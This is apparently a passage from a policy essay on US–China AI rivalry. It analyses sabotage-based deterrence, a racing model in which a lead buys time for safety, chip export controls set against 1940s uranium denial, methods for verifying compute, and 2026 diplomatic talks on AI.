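The means range from spying to missile strikes on a data centre. Between these are secretly corrupting a training run and openly hacking the data centre's cooling or power. The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, to build large data centres away from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only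 serves consumers.

The proposal depends on detecting progress in time. Satellites can find a large data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in an office messaging program or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that a system can become self-amplifying before its progress visibly accelerates. Spies might have to recognise the danger from how researchers were using their models, while the researchers themselves were still unsure.

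It is also hard to say where the line is. Hendrycks and colleagues separate research done entirely by AI from today's AI-assisted research. The distinction is clear in theory, but in practice the share of work that AI does, like the 9% estimate, can rise a little every month, with no event comparable to a nuclear test. A state that drew the line early would threaten ordinary commercial research, while one that drew it late might miss its chance. Inspections could help by giving both sides the same information, if they agreed on what to look for.

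It is also unclear whether anyone would believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. The historical evidence is mixed. The United States seriously considered an attack to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not carry one out. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might take the risk if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself at an explosive rate, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

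Supporters can reply that sabotage need not mean war. A cyberattack is cheaper and easier to deny than a missile strike, and training runs are unpredictable enough to hide one. But a victim who mistakes an attack for a hardware fault will just repair the fault and try again. The proposal relies on deniable attacks to avoid escalation and on openly declared threats to deter, and it is difficult to get the full benefit of both. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage only delays a project, so the saboteur would have to keep breaking in. On balance, the threat seems credible enough to make a secret dash for superintelligence riskier, but too vague to be the main thing keeping the peace.

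### Does a lead leave room for caution?

For anyone who takes these dangers seriously, the best argument for denying China chips is that a country far ahead can slow down and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple model for testing the idea.

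Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so being more careful slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does. Here *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

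Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stays back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values the leader's victory at 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3.

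Chip denial increases Δ, but it may increase *e* as well. Taking the lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 as the starting point, the results could be:

| Effect of chip denial | Lead, Δ | Enmity, *e* | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lead rises by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

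In the model, denial makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity. Nobody can measure either in these units, so the model cannot settle whether the actual controls have met this condition. By the model's reasoning, supporters need evidence that the controls have lengthened the American lead substantially, and critics need evidence that the controls have made China much more afraid of losing.

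Belief in a decisive advantage also makes matters worse, because a state that expects the winner to rule it has high enmity (*e*). If Ding is right and the loser can catch up by spreading the technology well, *e* is low and even a small lead leaves room for caution. The model only allows values of *e* up to 1, but the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, implies a higher value, meaning that a state would prefer disaster to defeat.

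In the model, the nearest competitor matters most, and for a leading American company that is usually another American company. Suppose a company leads China by 0.4 with an enmity of 0.8, and leads an American competitor by 0.05 with an enmity of 0.2. Its lead over China would allow a safety level of 0.5, but its lead over the American competitor would allow only 0.25. Further restrictions on chips for China would not raise that lower limit. More competitors generally increase the chance of disaster. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

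Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can raise the risk of disaster. In the same example with two teams, the chance of disaster is only 50% if neither knows its own or the other's capability, because neither can tell when it is close enough to win by taking a little more risk. This finding doesn't rule out the verification that Katzke and Futerman want or the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues want. Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is racing and ask what happens when the teams learn how close they are, whereas inspectors would check whether anyone was racing at all. An agreement could avoid much of the harm if it revealed whether a country was training a forbidden model but little about how good its permitted models were.

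The model leaves out some things that matter for chip controls. It has a single finish, so it cannot represent a leader that is overtaken later or a rival that attacks first. It also assumes that the leader will use any spare lead for safety, because the only drawback of safety in the model is lost speed. A real company can use the time to release a better product, and Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. A government that restricts China's chips to gain time for caution would also have to stop its own companies from using that time to go faster.

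## Can AI chips be denied or inspected as uranium was?

AI chips are harder to make than uranium was to find, so the countries that make them can keep most of them from a rival for some years. But a developer needs less compute each year to reach a given level of AI, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of uranium-235 for a bomb. This limits how long denial can delay a rival, and it would make an agreed cap on compute harder to verify than one on fissile material. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no limits on computing power.

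| | Uranium | AI chips | Easier to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ore in many countries | A few factories | Chips |
| Useful life | Practically permanent | A few years at the frontier | Chips |
| Buyers | A handful of governments | A worldwide market | Uranium |
| Substitutes | Poorer ore, at a higher cost | Weaker chips, better algorithms | Neither clearly |
| Finished product | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the file can copy a model | Uranium |
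| Minimum quantity | Physics sets a floor | No known floor, and the need keeps falling | Uranium |

Groves's attempt to monopolise uranium failed largely because geologists found much more of it once governments paid for the search. China cannot get EUV machines this way, because they have to be manufactured. Stalin could also make up for poor ore by spending more money and using prison labour, but forced labour would not increase the share of a factory's chips that work.

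A haul of smuggled chips is worth less in the long run than a haul of uranium was. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the oxide that Khariton and Kikoin found in a German tannery would have been just as useful ten years later. Chips also keep working for years, but they fall behind. If the leader's stock grows 2.5 times a year and the rival's stays the same, the ratio of the rival's stock to the leader's falls to 40% of its starting value after one year and 1% after five.

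The commercial market for chips makes denial harder. In 1945 hardly anyone but governments wanted uranium in quantity, so a large order from a stranger was suspicious. Millions of AI chips now go to ordinary businesses, which makes smugglers' orders harder to spot, and a Chinese company can rent chips abroad without moving them. Commercial demand also helps Washington, but only while high-bandwidth memory is scarce. American companies buy most of the world's supply for their own use, which keeps it from China much as the Combined Development Trust hoped to keep uranium from the Soviet Union.

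The finished products differ even more, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not the core of a bomb. Better designs reduced the material needed for a bomb, but not by much. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, and international inspectors now treat 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one. By contrast, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3.5 a year in one published estimate and 10 in another.

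### How long could denial delay a rival?

Suppose that a rival has a fixed stock of chips, and that a certain capability takes *k* times as much compute as the rival can muster. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, the rival must wait *t* years, where

*k* = *a*^*t*

The table shows how severe the shortage must be to cause each delay.

| Delay | Shortage needed if *a* is 3.5 | Shortage needed if *a* is 10 |
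|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| Five years | 525 times | 100,000 times |
| Ten years | 276,000 times | 10 billion times |

A real rival would also add chips, so the initial shortage would have to be even larger. But neither rate is certain to last ten years, and the rival would have to discover or copy the better methods.

The size of the market matters most for a delay of one year. China cannot build a new supply of advanced chips that quickly, so the outcome depends on how many foreign chips it can buy, rent or smuggle. It is realistic to hold a rival to less than a third of what it needs for that long, since the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States already has 16 times as much computing power for training as China.

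Delaying China by five years would require denying it almost all AI chips, which would fail if China could make enough itself. The difficulty of making chips therefore matters most over this period, and it strongly favours the United States because China is years behind in both memory and lithography. But China already has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a 525-fold shortage is possible only for capabilities that would need far more compute than anyone has yet used.

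Over ten years, the most important difference from uranium is that there is no fixed minimum quantity of chips. China might have its own EUV machines by then, but even without them, better algorithms would probably let it train models far better than today's on its existing chips. Denial could still keep China behind for that long, because the leader would have the better algorithms too, and more chips. But it could not reliably stop China from gaining a particular dangerous capability, and theft of the weights could end a delay of any length at once.

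Denying the Soviet Union uranium seems to have delayed its bomb by about a year. Chip controls may delay a rival somewhat longer, but probably not many times longer. To delay the spread of a capability any longer, a government would need its rival's agreement.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

American officials reached a similar conclusion about the bomb within months of Hiroshima. In January 1946 Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, gave the detailed work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company. The most influential was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Their proposal, published that March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

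The consultants reasoned that anyone who controlled uranium, and the few kinds of plant that turn it into bomb material, would control the bomb. Uranium is the only natural material that can start a chain reaction, and thorium becomes useful only after absorbing neutrons.

The consultants did not think inspection alone would be enough. If each country ran its own enrichment plants and reactors, inspectors would have to show that nobody was diverting a few kilograms to a bomb, and the plants' managers would have reason to obstruct them. The consultants wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants, while countries kept safer work such as research with small reactors. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess why a government was enriching uranium. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries.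 A government that seized those on its soil would gain little and would alert everyone else well before it had a bomb.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, before arranging controls.

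Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving up their bombs, the Americans would know how to make more. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to outvote them in the new authority. On 30 December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

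Some historians blame Baruch for insisting on removing the veto. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb. Stalin's actions support the second view, since he made the bomb a priority within two weeks of Hiroshima and did not slow the work during the negotiations.

The consultants' reasoning applies to chips only in part. The few factories that make AI chips would be easier to take over than the world's uranium mines, but they also supply much of the ordinary economy. There would also be no simple test for a violation, because a country can have a large data centre for peaceful reasons. Beijing could object to a freeze on computing power much as Moscow objected to Baruch's timetable. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, and a freeze would preserve that advantage.

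### How inspectors account for fissile material

The system that eventually emerged left the plants in national hands. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. At each plant the inspectors do a kind of bookkeeping:

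missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", about the amount needed for one bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Even if a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year measures it to within 1%, a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go unnoticed in its accounts. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved the material.

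Bookkeeping also misses whatever a government does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Many countries have since agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples of dust, which can contain traces of enriched uranium.

These rules are a poor precedent for the United States and China, because both are among the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, and it does not require those powers to accept such checks on their weapons programmes. The American–Soviet treaty of 1987 on medium-range missiles is a closer precedent. It allowed American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and check what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

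### How inspectors could check computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided the technical work into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known sites and finding hidden ones. They did not consider legal or commercial objections, or whether governments would accept the intrusion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to use.

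Counting chips at the factory would be the easiest step. Few plants make frontier chips or memory or do advanced packaging, so inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today and that nobody could currently hide a factory able to make such chips. The main weakness is that China would have to admit inspectors to its factories, because the scheme would require any factory that inspectors could not track to stop production.

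A count of new chips would miss chips already sold, but those would soon be a small share of the total. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, chips made before the count began would provide only 16% of it after two years. But there would still be millions of them, and they could train models.

Inspectors would also need a register of where each chip is, which seven of the eight proposals include. This needs little new technology, since owners could report serial numbers and inspectors could visit a random sample of sites. A chip could help prove its location by answering a timed message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away, unless someone has copied its secret key to a device elsewhere.

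The register's main weakness is the initial count of existing chips. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that its data centre survey located only 15% of the total. That survey looked only for large sites, and governments could require owners to declare the rest. But if the count missed just 1% of the total, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, more than the 145,000 in the earlier estimate for training Grok 4. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with 1% of a plant's plutonium.

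Satellite images of data centres could reveal some of the missing chips. Analysts can recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not necessarily for smaller ones, which can look like ordinary buildings. Informers, building permits and electricity records might reveal some of these, though small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Ansari notes that analysts cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by electricity use alone, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

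### Checking what the chips do

It is already partly possible to tell what a known data centre is running. Cloud companies keep records of which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much electricity. Ansari rates these records as ready for use, but each company sees only its own customers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In tests on ten model designs, it was right 95% of the time. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, and it does worse when a user splits training among several providers.

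Inspectors could also check a developer's declaration by repeating small parts of the training. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and compare the results. If *f* is the share of stretches that the developer has falsified, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the stretches were falsified, checking a sample of 60 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the developer had saved 10,000 stretches, the check would take only 0.6% of the original compute. But it would not detect a run that the developer never declared, and inspectors would need access to data and weights that companies want to keep secret. Cryptographers hope to prove what a chip did without revealing these secrets, but Ansari places such proofs among the least mature mechanisms.

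A meter inside each chip would be harder to evade. One design puts 10,000 tiny security blocks on a chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But there is no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and another 4 years to get them into widespread use.

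That is five and a half to eight years in total. If work began in 2027, the meters would become common between about mid-2032 and 2035, by which time China might be making advanced chips on its own machines. A treaty that relied on a few cooperative factories could then be much less effective. Ansari suggests that in the meantime engineers could settle for making sure that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, rather than making it impossible.

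If inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is doing, the simplest remedy is to have its power cut off and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider declared sites the manageable part of the problem. The remedy's weakness is political, since a government would have to let foreigners shut down businesses on its territory.

### Why a fixed limit would wear away

Suppose a treaty bans any training run larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, just small enough to escape detection by satellite, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% of the chips' top speed, or about a fourteenth of the limit. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3.5 each year, the site could match a model trained at today's limit after just over two years. If it falls tenfold each year, that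 would take about 14 months. A cheat who ran the site for a year instead of 100 days would get there sooner.

Negotiators could lower the limit each year to keep the same capability out of reach, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average, less than a sixtieth of the power a site must draw for satellites to detect it reliably. BLOOM is weak by today's standards, but better algorithms will let sites of that size train much better models.

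Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the limit falls, searching for hidden chips becomes impractical before the other two jobs, chip tracking and monitoring. Those still work, though they cost more. Existing proposals focus most on sites that inspectors already know about. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the beginning. This is a good reason to start tracking early, because each year without it adds chips that somebody might hide.

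Existing laws show how awkward it is to choose a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the hidden site in the example would pass in 29 days. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to focus on the most advanced models as training runs grow, but a treaty meant to keep a particular capability from spreading would have to lower its threshold.

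### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation system in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts on AI in Geneva in 2024.

At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups created there could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough. The channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than the Baruch Plan. As of mid-November, public statements had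 not explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He called it a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI in general. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The two governments set its next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

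Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without a human involved. He called this a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

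The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems, and that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version would cover many more operations than the 2024 agreement, if China accepts it.

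According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nobody has said how either country would check the other's compliance. Checking would be very difficult, because counting chips does not show whether an officer approved an attack. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

Trump has ruled out broader controls, at least in public. On the day he met Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for global cooperation. But the cooperation Xi describes is largely open-source models and help for developing countries, which would spread AI more widely.

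The two governments therefore discuss computing power mainly as a trade dispute. The United States announced its rule on rented chips a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the big disagreements that remained. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using the rule to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

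Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce on the agenda. An agreement to count chips would require much more of both leaders than anything they have announced so far. Bessent still argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead.
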